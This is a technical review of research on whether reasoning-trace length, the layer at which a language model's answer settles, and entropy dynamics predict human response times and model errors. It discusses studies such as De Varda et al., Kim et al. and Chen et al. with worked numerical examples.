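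So the path through the layers can contain information that the end point lacks, contrary to what a pure drift-diffusion process would imply. But this information predicted difficulty for humans, and it may not predict the model's errors. Computing time to decision also requires the correct answer, so it can't be done for questions whose answer is unknown. A usable signal would have to track the model's own final answer instead.

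Other evidence comes from reading, where people linger on unexpected words. Psycholinguists measure unexpectedness by surprisal, the negative log probability of a word given the text before it. Most studies take that probability from a language model's last layer. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) computed surprisal at every layer of 21 models and compared it with 15 sets of human data. Surprisal from earlier layers generally fit fast measures better, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word, while surprisal from later layers better fit slower ones, such as the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

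The contrast is clearest where different readers saw the same stories. When people pressed a key to reveal each word, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved the fit by 23.6 units on average and surprisal from the last fifth by 7.1. When they had to choose between two possible next words, which takes longer, the figures were 1.6 and 31.8. But for one set of N400 recordings, the logit lens gave the best fit in the earliest layers and the tuned lens in the latest. The order from fast to slow also did not hold in a wider range of measures, including second looks at a word.

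Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers resemble fast reading because both make little use of context. Surprisal from those layers correlates strongly with surprisal from a simple model that uses only the preceding word. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, found a related pattern using the layers' whole vectors. In English, early layers predicted first-fixation and first-pass reading times better than surprisal did, but surprisal better predicted total reading time. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, surprisal and other single-number predictors often did as well as the vectors or better. Both studies match stages of reading to regions of the network, but neither gives each word its own time, which an analogue of decision time would need to do.

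Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, provide such a measure. They follow a word's surprisal s from layer to layer and compute the average depth at which it changes, giving large changes more weight:

D = Σ vᵢ·|sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|, with vᵢ = (i − ½)/L

where L is the number of layers. Take a network of four layers. If surprisal goes from 10 to 6, 4, 4 and 2, this "resolution depth" is 0.375. If it goes from 10 to 10, 8, 6 and 2, the word ends up equally surprising but D is 0.69.

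Across ten models and eight English reading datasets (81,957 words in total), people read late-resolving words, and the words after them, more slowly than equally surprising words that resolved early. The effect is tiny. D improved the prediction of new reading times by 0.26 millinats per word, which makes each observed time about 0.026% more probable and is 2.1% of what surprisal contributed. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the layers, and untrained networks showed none, so it seems to come from the learned order of processing.

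The gain also varied considerably between datasets. It depended on one collection of newspaper articles for the GPT-2 models and on one collection of stories for the Pythia models. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight datasets as a sample of possible texts, the average net gain was 0.07 millinats, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.56. The gain over shuffled layers, a comparison that accounts for the penalty of fitting two extra coefficients, was more consistent, averaging 0.23 millinats with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44. The analyses were exploratory, and the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters.

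They tested two measures of the settling layer, the layer from which the top-ranked token no longer changes and the depth after which surprisal stays within 10% of its range from the final value. Neither predicted reading time, with gains of −0.004 and −0.013 millinats. An average across all layers is weakly related to human reading time, but in these data the settling layer had no detectable relation to it.

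### Reasoning tokens and reaction times

The correlations are much larger for reasoning traces. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of reasoning tokens models produced with the time people took on the same problems. The published version covers seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning and visual puzzles. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and five others showed similar patterns.

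Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the correlation between how much models write and how long people take averages 0.57 within a task and is 0.97 between task averages. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks because it uses one average per task, which removes most of the noise. It shows that models write more on the kinds of problem that take people longer, such as visual puzzles rather than sums. The correlation within a task is more relevant to an uncertainty signal because it compares problems of the same kind.

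In 2026 the same journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published three critical letters, and De Varda and colleagues replied to each. Marin Dujmović argued that similar behaviour does not imply a similar mechanism, much as a bird and a car can both cover ground without moving in the same way. De Varda and colleagues accepted this. They described the correlation as a fact about how two systems distribute effort when they adapt to the same tasks, and left open what the underlying algorithms are. This objection matters little for the use of trace length as a warning sign, because trace length could signal a model's uncertainty even if the model works differently from a human.

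*Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious objection. If tokens are the model's thinking time, they should help it reach the answer. Vankov and colleagues varied the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for problems as simple as 2 + 2. They concluded that it may have learned a template for how much to write on each kind of problem. De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and varies with several separate sources of difficulty.

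Where a model already solves nearly every problem, as reasoning models do in arithmetic, extra tokens may have no effect on accuracy because there is almost nothing left to improve. But if the template account is right, trace length reflects how hard a problem looks at the outset. It could still sort hard problems from easy ones, but it would not show whether a particular attempt had gone wrong.

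In the third letter, Yueqing Hu questioned whether the trace records the computation at all. Its tokens may influence later tokens without describing the steps that produce the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can track difficulty even if the trace is not faithful, and compared traces to the imperfect reports people give of their own thinking. That reply is adequate for a method that only counts tokens, but not for one that relies on the trace's content.

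### Changing the effort and the task

Hu and Wang then ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six of the tasks, leaving out the visual puzzles. The average correlation with human response times was almost the same at each setting (0.570, 0.567 and 0.562 on a transformed scale). Hu and Wang take this as a sign that training determines how a model distributes tokens among problems, while the effort setting only imposes an upper limit.

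The evidence for this is thin. The setting barely changed the length of the traces, and didn't change it at all on arithmetic, so it could hardly have disturbed the match. The Bayes factors, between 0.41 and 0.43, were also inconclusive. A separate training result they cite is more informative. When researchers trained smaller models to imitate a reasoning model's traces, the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The smaller models had learned to write long traces, but not to write longer ones for the problems that take people longer.

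Hu and Wang also partly answer the template objection. They compared sums that differ in one respect, such as two numbers against three, or no carrying against carrying, and the harder version produced longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. People took reliably longer over carrying when the sum was in digits but not when it was in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's traces were also reliably longer with carrying in digits. A template would have to be fairly detailed to produce these differences.

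However, the form of an arithmetic problem shows how hard it is, and a model could learn which forms call for more text. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, therefore used problems whose form reveals less about their difficulty. Participants read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explained what had happened in between. There were 160 stories and 120 participants. Since longer stories take longer to read, Arthur removed the effect of length from both the human and the model measurements.

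The remaining correlations between token counts and human time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 in seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained as a reasoning model and was only prompted to think step by step, reached 0.20. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, reached 0.33, but the difference was not statistically reliable, so some of the match may come from ordinary text generation. Arthur also found that a higher effort setting raised accuracy on the hardest third of the stories, which supports the view that extra tokens help when there is room for improvement.

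Averaging over repeated runs strengthened the match. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation rose from 0.41 with one trace per story to 0.55 with the average of 25, though the single trace also used a different temperature. This is encouraging for measuring how hard a problem is, but less so for judging a single attempt, because averaging discards the differences between attempts.

*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) shows the same gap between single cases and averages. In the study, 1,854 people and six reasoning models decided which of two invented social media posts was the worse violation of a hate speech policy. There was no officially correct answer, and Davidson varied the difficulty by changing which slurs the posts contained. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models' reasoning traces were 51% to 306% longer, depending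 on the model. Because Davidson set the difficulty in advance, this is better evidence of a shared response to difficulty than a correlation alone would be.

For individual decisions, trace length and human response time correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of slurs, the correlations were 0.85 to 0.93. Much of the difference arises because people's response times vary for reasons unrelated to the posts. Still, the length of one trace is a very poor predictor of how long a particular person would hesitate over the same pair.

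The match between reasoning length and human response time mostly disappears in a task with invented Italian words. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments. In one, people saw a real word and chose which of two made-up words was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they matched a made-up word to one of two real ones. The researchers compared people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 produced, using two prompts for each model. Only one of the eight correlations was statistically significant, at 0.28. With 50 items per experiment, the study could have missed a modest relation. But the models' choices also agreed poorly with people's, particularly when both options were made-up words. Reasoning length may not track human difficulty here because what makes an item hard for a person does not make it hard for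 the model.

### Which attempts last longer?

These studies all test whether problems that take people longer also take models longer. An uncertainty signal also has to distinguish a good attempt at a problem from a bad one. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) separates "difficulty registration", which means spending longer on harder problems, from "deliberation allocation", which is how a system distributes further work once it has run into difficulty, and in particular whether its long attempts are the ones that succeed.

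Wang reanalysed the data that De Varda and colleagues had released, together with the original human records. The main task was H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples and draws the resulting grid. In all five reasoning models with enough scored answers, traces tended to be longer on puzzles that took people longer, but the rank correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30). For DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, the correlation was −0.05.

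Failure looked very different in the two groups. In the four models with the most data, wrong answers had much longer traces than right ones, by 1.5 to 3.1 standard deviations of log length. In people, wrong attempts were marginally shorter. These raw differences mix the difficulty of the puzzle with the course of the attempt, so Wang fitted a regression that gives each puzzle its own baseline:

log t = α + β·c + β′·c·M + agent + puzzle + error

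Here t is seconds or tokens, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and M is 1 for models and 0 for people. The "agent" term accounts for overall differences in duration between people and the various models. For people, β is the log duration of successful attempts minus that of failed attempts at the same puzzle. The interaction β′ is how much that difference changes for models. On H-ARC it was −0.66 (confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50), so the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large in models as in people.

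Wang also fitted the data from people and models separately and repeated the analysis on INTUIT, a test of intuitive reasoning about short scenes, and Cortes, a test of relational reasoning. A positive number in the two middle columns means that successful attempts lasted longer than unsuccessful ones.

| Task | People alone | Models alone | Interaction in the joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
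| INTUIT | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Cortes | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

People's successful attempts at a given H-ARC puzzle lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, while the models' failed traces were about 31% longer than successful ones. The differences on INTUIT were in the same directions, although the human difference was not statistically significant.

Cortes is the exception. In the separate fits, successful attempts were longer for both models and people. In the joint fit, which uses only the 58 problems that both groups attempted and a single baseline for each problem, the estimate for models reversed sign, to −0.50. This is weak evidence about how models behave on Cortes, because the direction of the result depends on the choice of baseline and each model made only five to eight errors on the task.

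The human result on H-ARC is surprising because wrong answers were the slower ones in the moving-dot experiments. On H-ARC, however, people can fail quickly by giving up. Among wrong attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Adjusting for the number of edits cut the extra time that successful attempts took by about half. People were still slower on harder puzzles, which almost cancelled out the extra time of successful attempts in the raw comparison. Human time is therefore not a general standard for checking a model. On these puzzles, long attempts were more strongly linked to errors in models than in people.

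Wang explains the difference by the value of carrying on. A rational solver continues as long as

E[V(next state) − V(present state)] > κ

where V is the value of the best answer available at that point, E is the expected value and κ is the cost of one more step. A person who sees no way forward expects little improvement and stops. A model whose training rewards correct answers and puts no price on tokens would have a κ near zero, and could go on writing long after its prospects had faded. The traces fit this picture to some extent. At equal length, failed H-ARC traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", and failed Cortes traces repeated themselves more. But DeepSeek-V3, with no separate reasoning trace, also wrote more when it was wrong on Cortes, so longer output on errors cannot be only a product of reasoning training.

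These results are limited because each model answered each problem only once, so the study could not compare a model's correct and incorrect attempts at the same puzzle. The figures for models alone instead compare models that solved a puzzle with other models that did not. Successes on H-ARC were also rare. QwQ-32B, one of the models, solved 20 of 400 puzzles.

The human figures have a similar weakness, because the released data do not identify the participants. Careful people tend to be slower and more accurate, as people are in experiments that stress accuracy, and this could make successful attempts longer on average even if nobody gave up early. Wang proposes assigning token budgets at random and sampling each model repeatedly on each problem to find out what the extra tokens do. If accuracy stopped rising while traces kept growing, the additional text would be mostly wasted.

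### Borrowing the equations

Some researchers use the mathematics of decision time without claiming that models decide as people do. One approach fits a drift-diffusion equation to a model's hidden states, the vectors inside the network, as they change from sentence to sentence during reasoning. This separates a predictable direction of movement from random variation, and can help describe how a reasoning trace enters a faulty phase. But the drift here is movement through a space with many dimensions, which need not represent evidence for an answer, and the trace need not end at a bound. For example, the proof that slow answers are no worse than fast ones when all items are equally hard does not carry over, because it depends on two fixed bounds.

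*Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates a test taker's ability from which questions they get right, allowing for how hard the questions are. The paper treats language models as the test takers and trace length as response time, and gives each model an ability and a speed that can be correlated. If they are correlated, the length of a model's traces helps to estimate its ability. In theory and in simulations, this gave more accurate estimates and narrower confidence intervals than using right and wrong answers alone. The method helps to compare models with one another, but a correlation between ability and speed across models doesn't show whether, for any one model, a longer trace makes an answer less likely to be right.

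## Are answers that form in later layers more often wrong?

The settling layer has some relation to whether a model's answer is right, though it showed no detectable relation to how long people spend reading a word. On multiple-choice questions, answers that emerge in late layers are wrong somewhat more often. The relation seems to reverse over whole reasoning traces, where those with a larger share of late-settling tokens tend to end in right answers. The two findings use different definitions of settling, and the choice of definition matters a good deal.

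### Computing a settling layer

The idea comes from image recognition. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced "prediction depth", the layer from which a network's prediction stays the same through the final layer. Kim and colleagues credit the paper with validating prediction depth as a measure of how much computation each image needs.

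Researchers use a lens to read a distribution at every layer of a language model, then measure how far each one is from the final distribution. An answer's settling layer is the first layer from which this distance stays within a chosen threshold.

Suppose a model with eight layers chooses between answers A and B, and gives B a final probability of 0.90. With only two options, the simplest way to measure how far a layer is from the final output is the difference between B's probability at that layer and its final probability. The numbers below are invented.

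| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B, logit lens | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Distance from final | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Probability of B, tuned lens | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Distance from final | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |

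With the logit lens and a threshold of 0.2, the settling layer is 5. Layer 3 is also within the threshold, but layer 4 is not. A threshold of 0.1 gives layer 6, and 0.05 gives layer 7. With the tuned lens, the same three thresholds give layers 3, 4 and 6. One would expect the tuned lens to give earlier layers, given its training. One paper could therefore report layer 3 and another layer 7 for the same computation.

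Prediction depth depends only on which answer ranks first, not on distance. By this measure, B settles at layer 3 with the logit lens and at layer 1 with the tuned lens.

The choice of rule matters most for doubtful answers. Suppose B's probability stays between 0.47 and 0.53 in all earlier layers and ends at 0.55. Every layer is within 0.1 of the final value, so by the distance rule the answer settles at layer 1. But the most probable answer may still change at the last layer, in which case the prediction depth is 8.

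### Late answers on multiple-choice tests

Kim and colleagues measured prediction depth with the tuned lens. They tested Llama-3-8B, its instruction-tuned version, Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct on 11 multiple-choice datasets, which included science exams, reading comprehension, common sense and logic. Each answer was a single letter. At every layer, they kept only the scores of the answer letters and turned them into probabilities that sum to one.

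On average, right and wrong answers developed similarly. The probability of the letter the model eventually chose jumped at about the same layers in both cases, but stayed lower afterwards for wrong answers. The distributions of prediction depth also peaked at similar layers.

The researchers then correlated prediction depth with wrongness separately for each model and dataset, which produced 85 correlations because some datasets came in several versions. According to the paper's text, 97% of these are positive and 80% are below 0.300, but in its table 81 (95%) are positive and 58 (68%) are below 0.300. The values in the table average 0.23, and the highest is 0.484, for Mistral-7B-Instruct on science questions. Three of the four negative values come from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

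A correlation of 0.23 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63, if half of the answers are wrong and the depths at which right and wrong answers form are normally distributed with the same spread. This is better than guessing but too low for a useful detector.

Kim and colleagues conclude that answers form at particular layers largely regardless of the model's uncertainty, and that simple methods are unlikely to detect uncertainty from these dynamics. They add that the consistent sign of the correlations may indicate some ability to adapt. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the gap in depth between right and wrong answers was larger on datasets where the model did better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed a similar trend that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The two larger models showed no significant trend, so the evidence that more capable models adapt more is weak.

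The first conclusion seems slightly too strong, because average curves can coincide even when individual questions differ, and the higher correlations in the table are not negligible. A bigger problem is that the paper does not compare prediction depth with the probability at the final layer. Wrong answers ended with lower probabilities, so more of them were near ties, which a small change in a late layer can flip. Prediction depth could therefore be just a coarse measure of final confidence. The correlations also pool different questions, so they are not evidence about differences between answers to the same question.

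### Scoring the path through the layers

Bu, Zou and colleagues, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, a paper from the AAAI-26 conference, do without a lens. They take a token's vector at each layer and compute its cosine similarity to the vector at the last layer, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction. This gives a curve of similarities s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_L. They smooth the curve and find its sharpest bend, at a layer τ, ignoring the first few layers. Each token then gets two scores:

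stability = 1 − variance of s₁, …, s_τ

convergence = (s_L − s_τ) / (L − τ)

The paper defines the second score as the average change from one layer to the next, but the terms in between cancel, so the score depends only on the first and last layers in the average. High values of both scores are meant to indicate confidence. The method averages the two scores for each token, then adds up these averages over the answer, weighting each token by how much attention it gets from one part of the model's last layer.

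For the same similarity at the bend, the method counts a later bend as more confident. The last vector is identical to itself, so s_L is always 1 and convergence equals (1 − s_τ)/(L − τ). In a model with 32 layers and a similarity of 0.6 at the bend, convergence is 0.02 if the bend is at layer 12 and 0.05 if it is at layer 24. The method therefore favours tokens that change little at first and then approach their final form steeply.

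Bu and colleagues tested the method on six Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using four question-answering datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 and was higher than that of the best of six other methods, including semantic entropy, in all 24 comparisons. The paper's text gives the advantage as 3 to 8 points, on a scale where a perfect AUROC is 100. In its table, the margin over the best competitor ranges from 0.5 to 6.6 points and averages 3.2. The method needs only one answer per question, while its competitors typically sampled five answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it cut the running time from about 25 hours to one.

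The two scores do much worse alone. Across the same 24 cases, their AUROCs lie between 0.41 and 0.71, many close to 0.5. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, stability alone scored 0.41 and convergence alone 0.50, but the combination scored 0.72. That can happen if adding the scores cancels something irrelevant that affects both. For instance, a large change in the vector might lower stability and raise convergence whether or not the answer is right. This gap between the separate and combined scores makes it hard to say which feature of the path predicts errors. The vectors in the middle layers evidently contain information about errors, but the paper is poor evidence about when answers settle.

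### The layer at which inconsistency becomes readable

Another approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on each layer's vectors and find the first layer where it works. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, did this for five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their probes predicted whether a model would give inconsistent answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and called the question inconsistent if the answers' semantic entropy was above the median for that model and type of task. Each probe's only input was the vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

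The researchers preregistered a prediction that probes would reach an AUROC of at least 0.65 at an earlier layer for factual recall than for mathematical reasoning. The registered test examined five depths, from the input to the last layer. Probes reached the threshold earlier for recall by 13.6% of the network's depth (confidence interval 2.3 to 27.3), which narrowly met the registered criterion. A permutation test gave p = 0.052, and the gap shrank to 6.1 percentage points when the researchers dropped two late results from GSM8K.

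Ghosh and colleagues then reran the probes at 21 depths and required two consecutive depths to reach 0.65. Probes started to work at 6.8% of the depth for recall and 28.1% for reasoning, which widened the gap to 21.3 points (p = 0.004). The finer grid was an improvement, because onsets in the first test could take only three values. But the team designed the follow-up after seeing the first result and reused the same generated answers, so it strengthens the registered finding less than a new experiment would.

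For recall, the early signal may have little to do with the model's processing. In 9 of the 11 recall cases, the probe at the onset layer was no better than a classifier that used only which words the question contained. The onset also doesn't always move later as problems get harder. It came at 30% to 60% of the depth for the grade-school problems of GSM8K, but at 5% to 15% for the hardest competition problems in the study. Without GSM8K, the gap between reasoning and recall falls to 12.6 points, and the lower end of its interval is 1.3.

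The probes also predict consistency rather than correctness. The study therefore shows where information about answer entropy becomes available, but the answer may settle elsewhere.

### Late settling as a sign of effort

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, treat late settling as a good sign. They apply the logit lens to every token of a reasoning trace and compare each layer's distribution with the final one. Their distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions and, unlike some alternatives, has a fixed maximum and is the same in both directions. For the token at position t, the settling depth is

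c_t = the first layer l at which JSD(p_L, p_l) ≤ g

where p_l is the distribution at layer l, p_L the final one and g the threshold. The deep-thinking ratio is then

DTR = (number of tokens with c_t ≥ ρL) / (number of tokens in the trace)

The researchers set g to 0.5 and ρ to 0.85. In a 36-layer model, the ratio is the share of tokens whose distribution first comes close to its final form in layer 31 or later, even if it moves away again afterwards. In the eight-layer example, this looser rule would give layer 3 instead of layer 5 for the logit lens at a threshold of 0.2.

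Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of GPT-OSS at three effort settings each, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. They sampled 25 responses per question on three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. The ratio correlated positively with accuracy in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and test, with an average correlation of 0.687. The average correlation with accuracy was −0.594 for trace length and 0.605 for the best measure based on the final layer's probabilities.

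These figures describe groups of responses rather than single answers, so they are not comparable with the 0.23 from multiple-choice tests. The researchers sorted the responses by their ratio, divided them into five equal groups and correlated each group's average ratio with its accuracy. If accuracy rose steadily from 56% in the lowest group to 64% in the highest, the correlation would be 1, but using the groups to tell right answers from wrong ones would give an AUROC of only 0.53. The direction of the result is therefore fairly well supported, but the size of the correlation is little evidence of how well the ratio would identify a wrong answer. The groups also mix responses to different questions.

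The result also depends on the distance measure, which can even reverse the sign of the correlation. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the correlation was 0.869 with JSD, 0.633 with the cosine similarity between vectors, and −0.698 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an asymmetric measure related to JSD. Chen and colleagues reasonably attribute the negative correlation to numerical instability, since early layers spread probability over many tokens whose probabilities later drop to almost zero.

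Differences between types of token may help explain why late settling could mark doubt in an answer letter but useful work in a trace. In an example from Chen and colleagues, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while numbers after an operator settled late. An answer settled earlier once it had appeared in the trace. Rathi (2026) found a similar order in ordinary text in *LayerLens*, a master's project. In a 28-layer model, the rank of the correct next word became stable at layer 21.9 on average for conjunctions and 27.9 for proper nouns.

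A trace that keeps calculating new quantities will therefore have a high ratio, and one that repeats itself or relies on stock phrases will have a low one. On multiple-choice tests, however, Kim and colleagues' models had to give an answer letter immediately, with no trace before it. If such a letter settles late, the question was probably hard or the options were nearly tied. After a good trace, the answer should be almost a copy of what is already in the text, so late settling in the answer would be a bad sign even if it was a good one in the trace. This account fits both results, but it remains a hypothesis until someone measures the trace and the answer token separately in the same responses.

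The distance rule may also contribute. The diffuse distributions of the early layers are far from a confident final distribution but may already be close to an uncertain one. A high ratio could then partly reflect confident tokens instead of extra computation.

The ratio is also hard to interpret because it divides the number of late-settling tokens by the length of the response. In the paper's example of one problem solved correctly and incorrectly, the right response had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, and the wrong one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. The right response therefore had roughly 710 late-settling tokens and the wrong one 3,850. The wrong response had over five times as many, but its ratio was lower because it was over seven times as long. When the researchers raised the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, its accuracy rose but its ratio fell. They warn that the ratio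 may not be comparable between models or settings, and they use it mainly to choose among samples from a single model.

### Models that can stop early

Some models, unlike those discussed so far, have a variable depth. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) traces the idea to a 2016 method by Graves, which gave a recurrent network a unit for stopping its own computation. CALM, a 2022 system by Schuster and colleagues, let a language model skip the remaining layers for a token when the model's top probability was high, the token's vector had stopped changing, or a trained classifier signaled that the model could stop.

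More recent models vary their depth by running the same block of layers several times. Ouro, which *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced, has up to four such loops and a trained exit gate. After each loop t, the gate gives a probability λ_t of stopping there if the model has not stopped before. The chance of having stopped by loop t is

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λ_t)

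and the model exits at the first loop where this reaches a chosen threshold. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the running totals are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.84. A threshold of 0.5 then means an exit after two loops, and 0.8 means an exit after three. Huginn, another looped model, can stop when two successive loops give nearly the same distribution. Pagadala points out that Ouro's released code runs all four loops anyway and only then selects the one to read from.

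Looped models are convenient for studying when predictions settle because the normal readout can be applied after every loop, without a lens. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined eight models this way in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. In six of them, the top prediction after the first loop was already the final one for 76% to 89% of generated tokens. Huginn was the only model whose predictions settled gradually, with 33% of tokens settled after one loop and 90% after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops.

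Difficulty had little effect on how often the top prediction changed. The number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of five levels of competition mathematics. The one exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where the average rose from 1.3 changes to 1.7 as the numbers grew from one digit to three. The exit gates also did not closely match when the prediction became final. In runs of six loops, Ouro's fired 3.2 to 4.1 loops after that point.

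Variable depth helps models use computation efficiently. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that, on GSM8K, both Ouro and Huginn were more accurate with a variable exit than with a fixed one at every average depth. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) found that simple rules for when to exit, based on the confidence of the current prediction, often did as well as trained gates or better.

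A rule for when to stop looping can work well without being good at detecting errors. It has to recognize when further loops would not improve the answer, and further loops would not improve many wrong answers either. Pagadala trained a probe to predict whether Ouro's current answer would stay the same in all later loops, whether or not it was correct. Such a probe should stop after the first loop if the answer is already wrong and would never change. Pagadala evaluated the probe by how much computation it saved and how much accuracy was lost. It saved more than Ouro's own gate under one rule for choosing the thresholds and less under another.

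We found no direct test of whether a late exit predicts a wrong answer. The closest data come from *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026), which counted how Huginn's answers to 128 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests changed between various loops and the last. With these counts, we can compare questions whose answer at loop 16 of 32 already matched the final one with questions whose answer did not.

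| Test | Answer at loop 16 | Questions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Same as final answer | 108 | 40 (37%) |
| MMLU | Different | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| ARC-Challenge | Same as final answer | 99 | 18 (18%) |
| ARC-Challenge | Different | 29 | 9 (31%) |

Late answers were less accurate on MMLU and more accurate on ARC-Challenge. Using a late change to predict error would give an AUROC of about 0.55 on MMLU and 0.43 on ARC-Challenge. The samples are small enough that both differences could be due to chance. Huginn also got only 21% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so that result is weak evidence about models that can do the task.

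### What the last layer already contains

Any layer measure has to improve on the final layer's scores. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, studied how much those scores contain. For a choice between A and B, they take the difference between the two logits,

LD = logit of A − logit of B

If these are the only options, the probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(−LD)). An LD of 0 gives A a probability of 50%, and an LD of 2 gives it 88%. The sign of LD determines the choice, and its size serves as a measure of confidence.

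The researchers gave models that accept images the kind of task psychologists give people, such as choosing the patch with the higher contrast, and set the difficulty exactly. A model always gives the same logits for the same image, so they varied irrelevant details, such as the positions of the shapes, among images of equal difficulty. In all four models tested, answers were more often right when the difference between the logits was larger, even at a fixed difficulty. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the contrast task, the size of this difference predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for the difficulty of the image.

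In nearly every combination of model and task, LD also increased with the strength of the evidence when the answer was right and decreased with it when the answer was wrong. This is expected if LD tracks a noisy total of the evidence, because strong evidence seldom leads to an error, and when it does, the total is only just on the wrong side. The same pattern appeared in a memory task, in which the models chose the larger of two cities. In questions about blurred scenes of objects, adding LD to the amount of blur as a predictor of errors raised the AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072, but LD on wrong answers no longer decreased as the images became clearer.

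If the final logits behave like the evidence total in a drift-diffusion model that runs for a fixed time, the settling layer should add no information to them. Kumaran and colleagues' results make this more plausible for simple choices, but they come from final logits alone, so they do not rule out extra information in earlier layers. Adding the image's difficulty to LD raised the AUROC on the contrast task from 0.907 to 0.926, and a layer measure that tracked difficulty might provide part of that gain when the difficulty is unknown.

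Rathi compared a score based on the path through the layers with the final probability, using next-word prediction in a small Qwen model. Over 32,453 tokens, the score had an AUROC of 0.815, against 0.778 for the final probability. The comparison unfairly favors the score, because the path followed the rank of the *correct* next word, which nobody knows when the model is in use, and because Rathi fitted the score's weights on the same data. Even so, the score did worse than the final probability where that probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, with an AUROC of 0.601 against 0.837.

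A fair test would check, on new questions, whether the final logits and the settling layer of the answer the model gave predict its errors better than the final logits alone. Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on human data. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report such a test for models.

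## Does the course of entropy through a reasoning trace predict errors?

The entropy at the end of a reasoning trace partly indicates whether the answer is right. Recording entropy throughout the trace is worthwhile only if its rises and falls provide information that the final entropy doesn't, just as a settling layer must provide information that the final layer's scores don't. Researchers have tested this for both answer entropy and token entropy.

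### Traces whose answer entropy never rises

Zhao measures answer entropy from five completions, of at most 150 tokens each, after every step of a trace. The steps mostly begin at markers such as "Step 2:". Zhao uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A trace is monotone if

Hₖ₊₁ ≤ Hₖ + 0.01

at every step, where Hₖ is the answer entropy after step k. A step at which entropy rises by more than the tolerance of 0.01 is a violation.

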